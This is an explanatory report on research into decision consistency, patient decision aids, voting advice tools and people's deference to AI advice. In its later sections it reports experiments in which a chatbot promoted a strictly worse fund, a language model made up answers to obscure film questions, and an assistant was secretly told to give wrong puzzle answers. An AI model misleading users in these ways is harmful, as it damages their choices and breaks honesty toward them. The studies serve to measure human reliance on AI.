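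Herweg and colleagues then sorted the results, treating each person's behaviour on each rule as one case. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and changing her choices to obey it, and as intentional if she ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About a quarter of the cases fitted one of these descriptions, and 70% of those were intentional. In most of the other cases people had never broken the rule, and in the rest their behaviour was hard to interpret.

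The 70% figure depends heavily on whom the researchers count. Nielsen and Rehbeck counted only people who accepted a rule at the start. When Herweg and colleagues did the same with their own data, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule, for example from 73% to 43% for transitivity. Neither way of counting is obviously right. Excluding everyone who declined a rule removes the people most likely to disagree with it, but including them means that someone who declined a rule and broke it counts as an intentional violator if she changes nothing. In about 70% of the intentional cases, the person had declined the rule at the start and never changed her mind.

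Declining a rule is also weak evidence of rejecting it. As Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, someone who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway has little reason to let the rule choose for her. The share of deliberate violations in Bonn was therefore probably lower than 70%, though the regret example suggests it was well above zero.

Herweg and colleagues also varied how the lotteries appeared on the screen. When people could see what both lotteries paid on each ticket, 52% broke dominance at least once. Another 112 people saw only a list of each lottery's prizes, from smallest to largest, with their chances, and none of them broke it. The list may have prevented a mistake by making the better lottery obvious. But it also hid which prizes went with which tickets, so people couldn't see how much they might regret their choice. A designer who wants a tool's users to respect dominance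 could use the list, but some users might object that it left out something they cared about.

For the other three rules, the display had little effect on the share of clear violations that were intentional, but it did affect how many people broke the rules. With the list, the share of people who broke transitivity rose from 28% to 45%.

### What it means to leave a conflict alone

A person who doesn't resolve a conflict may disagree with the rule, fail to see the problem, find the options equally good, or be tired. The easiest way to find out is to ask her. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reports an experiment that did this with 596 Cornell students, who chose between hypothetical retirement investments. The same decision came up in several forms. In one question, the income depended on two coin tosses in a row, while another gave the resulting 25% chances.

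When a student had answered two forms differently, the program showed her both answers and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. It also asked about some pairs that already agreed, to test whether the question alone would make students change their answers. The 237 students who came back for a second session a few weeks later made 46% of their conflicting pairs agree but changed only 1.9% of the pairs that already did. Over the two sessions, conflicts fell from 22% of the possible cases to 8%.

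Cycles fell even more, from 38% to 5%. But the program responded to a cycle by asking the student to rank the options, and a ranking can't contain a cycle, so the drop is less impressive than it looks. To keep her original preferences, the student had to tick a box refusing to rank. The most common reason students gave for ticking it was that they didn't know what they preferred.

One kind of conflict didn't decline, with a rate of about 14% at both the beginning and the end. In these cases, students chose differently between a safe and a risky investment at age 50 depending on whether they had turned down a guaranteed income at 35. They may have seen giving up a sure thing as a relevant difference, even though it didn't affect what they could now win.

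When students left a conflict unresolved, 57% of the time they said the two situations were different enough to justify different choices. Another 25% of the time they said some of the options were equally good, which doesn't mean they rejected any rule. When they did resolve a conflict, they said 46% of the time that they had made a mistake and 38% of the time that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the rules, but the second could also mean that the questioning had helped to create the preference.

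If reconsidering helped the students uncover settled preferences, their reconsidered choices should have matched across the two sessions more often than their original ones. The share that matched rose only slightly, from 68% to 72%. Most students faced different sums of money in the second session, which would lower both figures, but even among those who faced the same sums, the share rose by only about five percentage points. Reconsidering improved consistency within a session much more than consistency between sessions.

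Fatigue is also part of why people leave conflicts unresolved. In one version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, so they accepted more rules and had more conflicts. They left 33% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity and 65% at their last.

When people leave an inconsistency uncorrected, it is hard to tell whether they don't see the problem or disagree with the rule. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people seldom correct violations of dominance, independence and branch independence because these rules, as Nielsen and Rehbeck presented them, involve mixtures of lotteries and are hard to follow. But Bayle and colleagues also interpret the persistent violations of independence as a rejection of that rule. If people don't understand a rule, a decision tool might help by explaining it more clearly, but if they reject the rule, the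 tool should stop flagging the conflict.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment suggests that both explanations are partly true. People who did worse on comprehension questions were more likely to leave their conflicts with independence alone, as one would expect if they hadn't understood them. Participants also took a cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Those who scored below average changed their lottery choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped independence (36% against 17%), while those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either (27% against 30%).

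If independence were simply correct and its violations were slips, the more reflective people should have been the most eager to follow it. One participant wrote about finding the choices that broke the rule the hardest, and eventually changing them all to follow it. Someone like that may be sensibly using the rule to settle choices they were unsure about, rather than discovering an error.

The experiments support tools that point out conflicts more than tools that correct them without asking. The case for flagging cycles is fairly good, since people often remove them once they see them. The case for flagging violations of independence is much weaker, because many people keep these after hearing the arguments. In both cases, a tool that treats silence as consent will wrongly count people who are confused or tired as agreeing.

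### From lotteries to moral choices

No one in these experiments had to decide who should get a hospital bed, but some of the findings probably apply to such decisions. People who approve of a general principle can break it as often as people who don't, and a good argument can move people towards a principle or away from it. It would be surprising if this happened only when people were choosing between prizes of a few dollars.

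The percentages may not carry over to moral cases. Nearly everyone agrees that the prizes and their chances are what count in a lottery, and the disputes are about extras such as regret. People often disagree about which features of a moral case count at all. Someone who would break a promise to meet for lunch to help an injured stranger, but not to finish a novel, isn't contradicting herself. Benjamin's students defended a conflict more than half of the time by saying that the situations were different, and people judging moral cases will usually have more differences to point to.

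People may also care more about consistency when their choices affect others. A gambler who violates the independence axiom owes nobody an explanation, but if a hospital gives its available bed to the younger patient on Monday and to the one who has waited longer on Tuesday, the patient who loses out on Tuesday can fairly ask why the rule changed. On the other hand, a nurse may find it much harder to give up a conviction about confidentiality than to switch from one lottery to another, even if she admits that the conviction conflicts with another of her beliefs.

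Nielsen and Rehbeck's way of measuring approval would also work less well for moral judgments, because someone might accept a moral principle completely and still refuse to have her decisions made by applying it. Researchers could instead show people pairs of their own moral judgments and ask, as Benjamin and colleagues did, whether it makes sense for the two to differ. But the researchers would first have to choose pairs of cases that are alike in every way that matters, and people with different values would choose different pairs.

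## Whether decision aids bring choices into line with people's values

The lottery experiments tested whether people want their choices to fit together. Medical researchers have run many more trials on values congruence, which means whether people's choices fit what matters to them. Most of these trials test patient decision aids. These are pamphlets, videos or websites that explain the options for a medical decision, including the benefits and harms of each, and help patients work out which benefits and harms they care about most.

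### What a patient decision aid looks like

Mass General's *Lung Cancer* is an aid for people with a high risk of the disease, mainly older people who have smoked heavily. They have to decide whether to have a low-dose CT scan every year. The opening page tells readers that they may want a say in the decision or may simply want to follow their doctor's recommendation, and that the information will be useful either way. The aid then takes them through five steps:

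1. Get the facts. The options are a yearly scan or no yearly scan.
2. Weigh the two options side by side.
3. Say what you care about most.
4. Note which option you currently favour.
5. List anything you still need before you can decide.

At the end, the reader has a record of her answers to discuss with her doctor or family.

The scan is a good subject for such an aid because people who know the same facts can reasonably choose differently. *MyLungHealth, a Patient-Facing Education Tool for Lung Cancer Screening* explains that screening has cut deaths from lung cancer by about 20% but also produces false alarms, some of which lead to invasive procedures that the patient didn't need. Smokers may differ in how much they dread false alarms and in how many they would accept for a better chance of catching a cancer early.

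In the third step, patients answer questions about their values, in a format that varies widely between aids. NHS England's *Making a decision about* (2022), an aid for people with hip arthritis, uses a simple format. Patients put a cross on a line between "yes" and "no" next to statements such as "I find my pain unmanageable". They can then discuss their answers with a health professional before choosing among self-help, tablets and injections, and surgery. More elaborate aids score the answers and show which treatment fits them best.

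### What the trials found

The largest summary of the evidence comes from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions. The trials compared aids with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing. The percentages below come from the counts in *Evidence Profile Q1*, which the Registered Nurses' Association of Ontario (RNAO) compiled from the review.

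| Outcome | With an aid | With usual care | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| The choice matched the patient's informed values | 45% | 28% | 21 |
| The patient judged the risks accurately | 46% | 24% | 25 |
| The clinician made the decision | 15% | 23% | 21 |
| The patient made the decision | 55% | 45% | 20 |
| They made it together | 36% | 36% | 23 |

After weighting the trials, the reviewers estimated that people with an aid were 1.75 times as likely to make a choice that matched their informed values. They were also 28% less likely to leave the decision to the clinician, and they scored about 12 points higher on knowledge tests marked out of 100.

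Decision aids made no clear difference to regret. But patients who received usual care scored only about 16 out of 100 on the regret scale, so there was little room for improvement. Regret also depends on how the treatment turns out.

The reviewers have high certainty in most of these results but only moderate certainty in the result on values. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* attributes this to the small share of trials that measured that outcome. According to RNAO, the reviewers also found signs of publication bias, so trials with disappointing results may be missing from the literature. The size of the effect varied widely between trials, but its direction was generally the same.

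Even with an aid, more than half of the participants didn't make a choice that counted as matching their informed values. The measure's requirements make this result less alarming than it sounds.

### How researchers calculate congruence

The most common measure of informed choice combines whether a person knows enough about an option, whether her attitude to it is favourable, and whether she takes it. Reder and Kolip (2017), in *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?*, used these three components in a German trial that drew a sample of 7,400 women aged 50. Four invented women illustrate the scoring.

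| | Knows enough | Attitude to screening | What she does | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Favourable | Has the mammogram | Yes |
| Britta | Yes | Unfavourable | Declines | Yes |
| Clara | Yes | Unfavourable | Has the mammogram | No |
| Doris | No | Favourable | Has the mammogram | No |

Doris, like Anna, acts on her attitude, but her choice doesn't count because she lacks the facts. An aid could therefore raise the score by teaching Doris about mammograms, even if her attitude and decision stay the same.

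Greater knowledge alone could account for much of the gain. Suppose 80 of every 100 women act on their attitudes and 35 of the 100 know enough. If the two are unrelated, 28 women will meet both conditions. If an aid then raises the number who know enough to 56 and changes nothing else, about 45 will meet both. No woman's choice fits her attitude any better in this example, yet the percentages who meet both conditions match those in the 2024 Cochrane review. Real aids probably do more than this, and it is good for patients to know the facts. But we can't tell from the Cochrane figure how much of the gain comes from knowledge and how much from a better fit between values and choices.

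A more direct test is to give everyone the information and only some people the exercise on values. Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021), in *Clarifying Values*, reviewed trials that did this. In the 11 trials with usable figures, the exercises reduced choices that conflicted with people's stated values by about four percentage points. That is a real benefit, but far smaller than the 17-point difference in the table above. The comparison is rough because the two reviews measured congruence differently. In addition, many participants in the exercise trials were making imaginary decisions.

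### When the exercise is also the test

Witteman and colleagues found that multicriteria decision analysis did better on congruence than the other types of exercises. It uses a program to score the treatments by the patient's own weights, as the weighted-value model did for two jobs. Open discussion of values, which many clinicians would prefer, didn't show strong results.

A patient who always deferred to a decision aid, without thinking about her reasons, would get a perfect score for congruence between her values and her choices. Suppose a patient choosing between surgery and radiotherapy for lung cancer gives 70 points to being sure the cancer is gone and 30 to a quick recovery. The program shows that surgery fits these weights better, and she chooses it. A researcher who compares her choice with her weights will record a match, even if she chose surgery only because the program put it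 first.

Witteman and colleagues raise this problem, noting that the advantage "may reflect similarities between the process and the outcome". They still recommend that designers consider the method, which seems reasonable if nobody treats the score as proof that patients thought harder about their values.

The exercise can also change the values it is supposed to record. Witteman and colleagues describe a trial with about 600 men who were considering a blood test for prostate cancer. Some chose between pairs of imaginary tests, which slightly reduced the share who named the risk of dying as the most important consideration. Others rated and ranked the considerations one by one, which increased it. Neither exercise changed how many men intended to have the test. A researcher checking whether the men's intentions matched their values would therefore get different answers depending on which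 exercise the men had done. The problem of constructed preferences thus also affects a measure that researchers use to judge decision tools.

In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) asked 282 people who had had other cancers to imagine having early lung cancer and choose between surgery and precisely targeted radiotherapy. The two treatments offered about equal chances of survival. Everyone read the same information. Before choosing, one group ranked six features of treatment by importance. Another group compared 12 pairs of unnamed treatments, such as one with severe side effects and a high certainty of success and one with almost no side effects and a low certainty. A third group did no exercise.

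To calculate congruence, the researchers took the feature other than survival that mattered most to each person and checked whether the person preferred the treatment that was better on that feature. The odds of a match were about 2.4 times as high for people who had compared pairs as for people who had done no values exercise.

But the researchers didn't measure everyone's values in the same way. They inferred the top feature from the comparisons for the group that compared pairs, and took it from the rankings for the other two groups. The group with no exercise ranked the features only after stating which treatment it preferred. Some of the difference may therefore come from the measurement. People who had compared pairs also felt no clearer about their values than the others, and all three groups rated their clarity between 81 and 85 out of 100.

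The exercise also affected which treatment people wanted. On a scale from 0 for surgery to 10 for radiotherapy, the average preference was 6.3 with no exercise and 5.0 after comparing pairs. (The paper's text calls this a shift towards radiotherapy, but the averages show the opposite.) Since everyone had read the same facts, the questions themselves seem to have moved people towards surgery. Yılmaz and colleagues suggest that the comparisons may have made surgery's main advantage, its greater certainty of success, easier to see. If so, the exercise helped people notice something relevant, but a different set of pairs could have made surgery's side effects easier to see.

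Researchers could avoid part of this problem by asking about values well before the exercise, using a different method. They could also ask patients later how they feel about the decision. Witteman and colleagues mention a trial in which a values exercise reduced regret, but only a year after patients had acted on their decision. Few trials follow people for that long.

### Whether aids push people in one direction

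Some decision aids greatly change how many people choose each option, even though they leave the values to the patient. In *Values Clarification Methods in Decision Support Tools for Lung Cancer Screening*, Crossnohere, Negash and colleagues (2025) found that tools roughly doubled the odds of having the scan (pooled odds ratio 1.98, nine trials). If 15 of every 100 eligible people would have been screened without a tool, about 26 would be screened after using one, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 36.

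Individual trials of lung-screening tools have had mixed results. *Patient and Healthcare Provider Barriers in the LDCT Lung Cancer Screening Continuum* reports that 37.7% of patients were screened after a tool was used in primary-care visits, compared with 21.1% without it. A video did no better than a brochure, and an information film made no significant difference. Some people decided against the scan after learning about false alarms and how small the benefit was. Tao, Tang and Jiao (2026), in *Effectiveness of interventions for increasing lung cancer screening uptake*, pooled 11 trials of decision aids and other kinds of help, such as staff who guide patients through the process. They found that these modestly increased screening overall, and that programmes combining several kinds of help increased it more.

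For other decisions, aids have shifted people's choices the other way or not changed them. In the previous edition of the Cochrane review, Stacey, Légaré and colleagues (2017) found that aids reduced the number of people choosing the blood test for prostate cancer by about 12%. They also seemed to reduce major elective surgery by about 14%, but they increased the number of people starting new diabetes medication. According to *Breast cancer screening motivation and behaviours of women aged over 75 years*, aids may make older women less likely to plan further mammograms past the recommended age. In *Improving Breast Cancer Outcomes by Enhanced Activities in Early Detection and Diagnosis*, Halvorsrud, Fowler and colleagues (2026) looked at several kinds of cancer screening in countries with universal healthcare. They list measures that significantly increased screening, such as fixed appointments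 and follow-up calls. Decision aids are not on that list, but paper aids improved knowledge and informed choice.

Decision aids tend to increase lung screening, which fewer than 20% of eligible Americans regularly get despite its benefits, and to reduce tests and operations whose benefits are more doubtful, so they don't simply lead people to choose more medical care. Accurate information would produce this pattern by correcting people who had underestimated or overestimated a benefit. But so would aids slanted towards current medical opinion by designers who agreed with it.

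The total number of people who choose an option doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Imagine 100 smokers, of whom 60 would want the scan if they understood the facts and 40 would not.

| | Screened, of the 60 who would want it | Screened, of the 40 who would not | Total screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| An aid that informs | 31 | 2 | 33 |
| An aid that pushes | 23 | 10 | 33 |

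Both aids roughly double the odds of screening. The first does so by helping people get what they would want, while the second raises screening both among people who would want it and among those who would refuse it if they understood the facts. Researchers need to report who changed their minds, as well as how many did, to distinguish between these effects.

In the lung-screening results, Crossnohere and colleagues found the increase both with tools that included an explicit exercise on values and with tools that didn't address values at all, so helping people clarify their values can't be the whole explanation. Some of the increase may come from the facts the tools present, and some simply from raising the subject with people who had never considered the scan.

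Facts alone can change behaviour. *Nudging to increase the uptake of cancer screening* describes a trial in which 39% of patients who saw numerical information were screened for bowel cancer, compared with 27% of those who got only basic information. Encouraging messages about what other people do made no significant difference. Better information seems to have caused the extra screenings, since the numbers gave patients something relevant to weigh.

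The same review describes a trial in Malta that changed the reply options and their wording in an invitation letter. Participation among men rose from 39.5% to 42.9%. That looks more like a push, because the wording of a reply slip gives men no information about whether the test is worth having. It may still have done some good, for example by prompting men who already wanted the test to reply. A designer can check for this kind of influence by giving different people the same facts in a different order or wording and seeing whether their choices differ on average.

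Another sign that decision aids work by informing people is that different people respond differently. In one trial from Witteman and colleagues' review, an exercise on values reduced prostate screening among white men but increased it among African American men, who have a higher risk of the disease. An exercise that simply pushed men toward one choice would probably have moved both groups the same way. But the trial included only 199 men, so the difference between the groups could also be chance.

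Some tools openly encourage a particular choice. In *Prediction-Augmented Shared Decision-Making and Lung Cancer Screening Uptake*, Caverly, Wiener and colleagues (2024) studied one that helps clinicians decide how strongly to recommend a lung cancer scan to each patient. After six sites introduced it, screening increased, especially among patients with the most to gain. Those patients had a 24.8% predicted chance of being screened, compared with 15.8% for patients with an intermediate benefit. Tailoring the recommendation in this way is probably better than recommending the scan equally strongly to everyone. But the tool estimates only medical benefit, and a patient who stands to gain several months of life may still care more about avoiding biopsies.

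The question matters more in the United States than elsewhere because Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, pays for the scan only after a documented visit that includes a decision aid. With aids used so widely, even a slant that no patient would notice could affect many people's choices.

### Matching voters to parties

Voting advice applications do for elections what the more elaborate patient aids do for treatments. A voter rates how much she agrees with each of a list of political statements, for example from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The program then ranks the parties by how well their positions match her answers.

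| Statement | Voter | Party X | Party Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Build nuclear power stations | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Lower the voting age to 16 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Cut income tax | 2 | 5 | 1 |

If the program counts identical answers, it recommends party X, which gives the same answers as the voter on wages and nuclear power but opposes her on the other two questions. If it adds up the distances between answers, it recommends party Y, which is on her side of every question but holds each view more strongly than she does. Party Y's total distance is 4, compared with 6 for party X. Which party suits her better depends on whether she minds extremism more than opposition, and neither formula takes that into account.

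The choice of statements matters just as much. If the designer drops the statements on the voting age and income tax, party X wins under both formulas. If the designer keeps all four statements but lets the voter give double weight to wages and nuclear power, the parties tie on distance.

A voter who follows the recommendation will score perfectly on congruence, for the same reason as the patient who follows her program. But it is even harder to tell whether a tool is informing people or pushing them in voting than in medicine, because doctors can at least find out whether a scan saves lives, whereas voters disagree about what a good result would be. The best available check is to test the same voter with several formulas and several sets of statements, and show her whether the recommendation changes.

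A chatbot that advises voters also sets which issues come up and how much each counts. Journalists and rival parties can inspect these choices when a voting tool uses a published list of statements and a fixed formula. In an open conversation, the choices may vary from one voter to the next, and a voter who sees only her own conversation can't notice the difference.

### Speaking for patients who can't speak

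An unconscious patient can't reject a recommendation the way voters and other patients can. Doctors usually ask a relative what she would have wanted. Relatives get this wrong in about a third of cases, according to research cited in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026), and some patients have nobody to ask. Earlier AI tools for planning these decisions use language models to help people explore their values and notice conflicts among them while they are still well. Sim and colleagues wanted to see how people would react to a program that went further and decided for them.

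They built a prototype called ACPAgent, which ran on the language model GPT-4o, and tried it in four workshops with 15 people aged 40 and over. Six of the 15 couldn't name anyone they would trust to decide for them. Each participant trained the program as follows:

1. She chose the daily activities and goals of care that mattered most to her, and rated how much pain and expense she would accept for a longer life.
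2. She read a scenario and decided whether she would want doctors to attempt resuscitation if her heart stopped.
3. She then saw the program's decision and its reasons, and said whether she agreed.
4. She gave feedback and could change her preferences before the next scenario.

The five scenarios ranged from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives who disagreed about what to do.

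Participants agreed with the program in 65 of 75 cases, or 87%. In nine of those cases, they had first chosen the opposite but changed their minds after reading the program's reasons, so the program matched their original decisions in only 56 cases, or 75%. The lower figure better indicates how well the program would do for an unconscious patient, who can't read the reasons and reconsider.

Even 75% is only slightly better than a much simpler rule would have achieved. The paper lists every decision, and a rule of attempting resuscitation in the first two scenarios but not in the other three would have matched 53 of the 75 (71%), without using any information about the individual patient. Nobody could have chosen that rule so well before seeing the answers, but personal details still seem to have added little to what the scenarios alone would predict. With 15 participants and an older model,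 the study can't show how well such programs could do.

When participants disagreed with the program, they said it left out things such as their family's feelings, the cost, or a realistic view of their chances. Nine of the 15 also changed at least one of their stated preferences during the session. Such changes are a problem for any record of a patient's wishes, including a signed form, because the patient may lose consciousness years after she last updated it.

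In the nine reversals, the program may have reminded people of something they cared about, or it may have talked them into a new view. Sim and colleagues suggest that its reasoning helped people reflect on their own views, but they did not measure later whether people kept the new ones.

Participants imagined that such a program could help them work out their wishes, let them rehearse hard decisions, defend their earlier wishes if relatives disagreed, or make the decision, subject to a human's approval. The first two roles have a clear advantage because the person can still correct mistakes. If the program tells a man that it would refuse resuscitation on his behalf because he fears pain, he can reply that he would put up with a lot of pain to see his daughter married in June. If he is unconscious, his doctors may find the program's estimate useful when they have nothing better, but they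 should treat it as a prediction and not as his consent.

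## Whether people keep judging for themselves once machine advice is available

In Sim and colleagues' workshops, people decided whether they would want resuscitation and then read a program's decision and the reasons for it. In nine of 75 cases, they switched to the program's decision. They may have been persuaded by its reasons, or they may have accepted its decision without weighing them. Their final answers are the same either way, so researchers have run experiments in which they give wrong advice, leave out the reasons or say the advice came from a human.

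The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined the term "automation bias" in the 1990s, when they studied how pilots used automated cockpit systems. This bias can lead to two kinds of error. A pilot may shut down a healthy engine because a warning light signals a fire, although every other instrument reads normal. Or she may miss a real fault because no warning appeared. Researchers later found similar errors in medicine, where some doctors overlooked a tumour on a scan because the software hadn't marked it.

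Other researchers found the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a program's advice more readily than the same advice from a person. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* traces it partly to an expectation that machines should be perfect. People who see a program make one mistake may conclude that it doesn't work, while they blame a human's mistake on circumstances. In *Me vs. the machine?*, 283 people rated whose advice they would prefer on ten topics, from 0 for AI to 100 for a human. The average was 63, a fairly large preference for humans (d = 0.74). People leaned towards AI only on technology and software, and they wanted a human most for advice on relationships. Aversion also appears in people's behaviour in some experiments. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, people took longer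 to evaluate advice from AI than from a human, and in one of two experiments they agreed with it less on difficult cases.

### AI advice on investments

Investors sometimes discount AI advice too. The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) describes experiments in which 3,600 Americans saw forecasts for the S&P 500 share index. Participants moved their own expectations towards the forecasts, but by less when AI had helped produce them.

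A chatbot can sway people toward a worse choice as well as a better one. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was strictly better. According to Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026), the study had 3,700 participants, and the better fund paid more in every possible outcome. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of people who chose correctly fell from 64% to 34%. When it promoted the better one, the share rose by more than 20 percentage points. Human advisers whom the researchers paid to promote a fund also swayed people, but significantly less.

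The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as belonging to a bank and disclosed the bank's financial interest. This is surprising because the review *Advice from artificial intelligence* describes a retirement-investment study in which people's use of AI advice depended on how much they trusted the firm behind it. The content of the advice may explain the difference. People who see only a forecast have little to judge it by except its source, so they discount it if they distrust the source. A chatbot can give reasons and answer objections, and people who are busy following the argument may forget who is paying for it.

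### Wrong answers to factual questions

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether people still admit ignorance when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, so that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always make up an answer. Only some participants could see the model's answers. Everyone could say "I don't know" or leave a question blank, and the table gives the share of questions on which they did.

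| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI answers on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded AI answers on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: recorded answers, no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2: recorded answers, money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3: as in 2, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3: as in 2, with a reminder of the stakes before every question | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answers shown automatically, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
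| 4: AI answers shown automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

People in the second experiment may have guessed more because they had to rate their confidence after each answer. When no money was at stake in that experiment, people without AI rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average, while people with AI rated theirs at 76.

Across the last three experiments, people without AI and with no money at stake got 27.5% of the questions right, compared with 9.2% for people with AI. The share of correct answers could not have fallen if the AI had only answered questions that people would otherwise have left blank, so some people must have given up correct answers that they knew or would have guessed.

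When people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer, they consulted the AI less often and got more answers right than when no money was at stake. They still declined far less often than people without AI. In the third experiment, people with AI answered 16% of the questions correctly, declined 8% and got the other 76% wrong, so they lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions. People without AI lost about 3 cents.

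Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, since the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions to make the model fail. Chatbots can be good at film trivia, and three newer models the researchers tried, including GPT-5.5, often got five of the six questions right. Someone who has found chatbots reliable on film trivia has some reason to believe this one. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people are less likely to say "I don't know" when an answer is available than that they were foolish to accept it. Nobody has yet tested whether the effect is as large when the AI is usually right.

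This defence works less well for the puzzles in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), because participants could check the answers themselves. The puzzles came from a version of the cognitive reflection test. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but a little arithmetic shows that it costs 5.

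Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem while still thinking about the rest. In their first experiment, 359 people tried seven puzzles, and about two-thirds of them could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

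People without the assistant got 46% of the puzzles right. People with access to it got 71% right when it was programmed to be correct and 32% when it was programmed to be wrong, a large difference by the usual standards (Cohen's h = 0.81). They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

The gap between those last two figures, 13 percentage points, roughly measures how well people told good advice from bad. Someone who never checked would have a gap of zero. In a later experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid half of them for each correct answer and told those people after every puzzle whether they were right. That half followed 92% of the assistant's right answers and 58% of its wrong ones, while the other half followed 88% and 80%. In another experiment, a 30-second time limit made people less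 accurate but had no reliable effect on how well they told good advice from bad.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow them.

Access to the assistant also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of its advice was wrong. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, reports an experiment with 440 people. When a computer's recommendation disagreed with their own judgments, they became less confident, especially if they rejected it. These results could both be right, even though they seem to conflict. Shaw and Nave's participants could consult the AI before they had an answer of their own, so it often gave them one. A person who has already made up her mind is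 more likely to take disagreement as a reason for doubt.

### When following advice is reasonable

Defenders of deference can reply that people ought to follow an adviser that judges better than they do. Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender can be sensible for this reason, and their results support the reply more than the term "surrender" suggests. People with the assistant solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, compared with 46% for people without it, even though the assistant was wrong half of the time. If people had followed it just as readily at other error rates, it would have helped them as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. The threshold is that low partly because many people would have given the assistant's wrong answers anyway.

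There is also evidence that machine advice can benefit people investing real money. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied American investors whose wealth-management platform had introduced an AI assistant. After they started using it, they shifted 7.6 percentage points of their investments from individual shares to index funds, relative to investors who had not yet started. The expected return they were giving up through poor diversification fell by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points for the investors who had been least diversified. Investors chose when to start using the assistant, so some may already have been planning to diversify. Still, exercising their own judgment seems a poor reason for these investors to have ignored good advice.

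Baldinger's investors benefited from being willing to listen to their assistant, but that willingness would have hurt them if the assistant had promoted the worse fund, as Greubel and colleagues' chatbot did. Deferring is therefore safer for people who would notice if the advice got worse. Participants in these experiments often didn't notice, though Shaw and Nave's participants improved once they got feedback and had a reason to care. Outside the laboratory, people seldom find out within a minute whether the advice was right.

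### Shifting on moral questions

Researchers can test whether people respond to an adviser's reasons or only to its verdict, even on contested moral questions, where they can't compare how often people follow right and wrong advice. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested this with everyday dilemmas in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds it would sell for $300 online. Participants used a slider to show what the person should do, and the researchers scored the answers from −50 for the selfish option to 50 for the generous one.

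The first study had 189 British participants and six dilemmas. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, which favoured either the selfish or the generous option. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from Frederick Shields, an invented philosopher with a PhD. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read generous advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, but the label did not significantly change how far the advice moved them. With so few participants, the study could have missed a difference of around ten points in either direction.

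The second study tested whether an adviser's record matters. Its 490 participants answered a dilemma, then tried out a program called AdviceAI before seeing its advice on that dilemma. For half of them, AdviceAI gave deliberately terrible advice. For example, it recommended daily interpretive dance and three varieties of potted plants to someone who asked how to deal with lazy teammates. These participants rated its advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, while those with the useful version rated it at 38.

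Everyone then saw sensible-sounding advice like that in the first study. The selfish version moved people about 18 points towards the selfish option, whether AdviceAI had previously been useful or absurd. By the end, people who had seen the absurd advice rated the program's advice at about zero, so the last piece of advice had partly improved their opinion of it. People seem to have judged each answer separately instead of relying on the program's record.

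That could still mean that good reasons persuaded them. In the third study, 663 people answered a dilemma, used the good version of AdviceAI and then saw it recommend the selfish option in one of three ways:

- With good reasons, such as the extra $100 and the uncle's likely understanding.
- With no reasons, only a recommendation and a neutral restatement of the dilemma.
- With absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if they sell for only $200.

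Recommendations without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. Good reasons moved them about 10 points, judging by the averages, but the difference between the two effects was small enough to be due to chance. Absurd reasons moved people 7 points away from the selfish option. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this reversal, and they advise caution about it.

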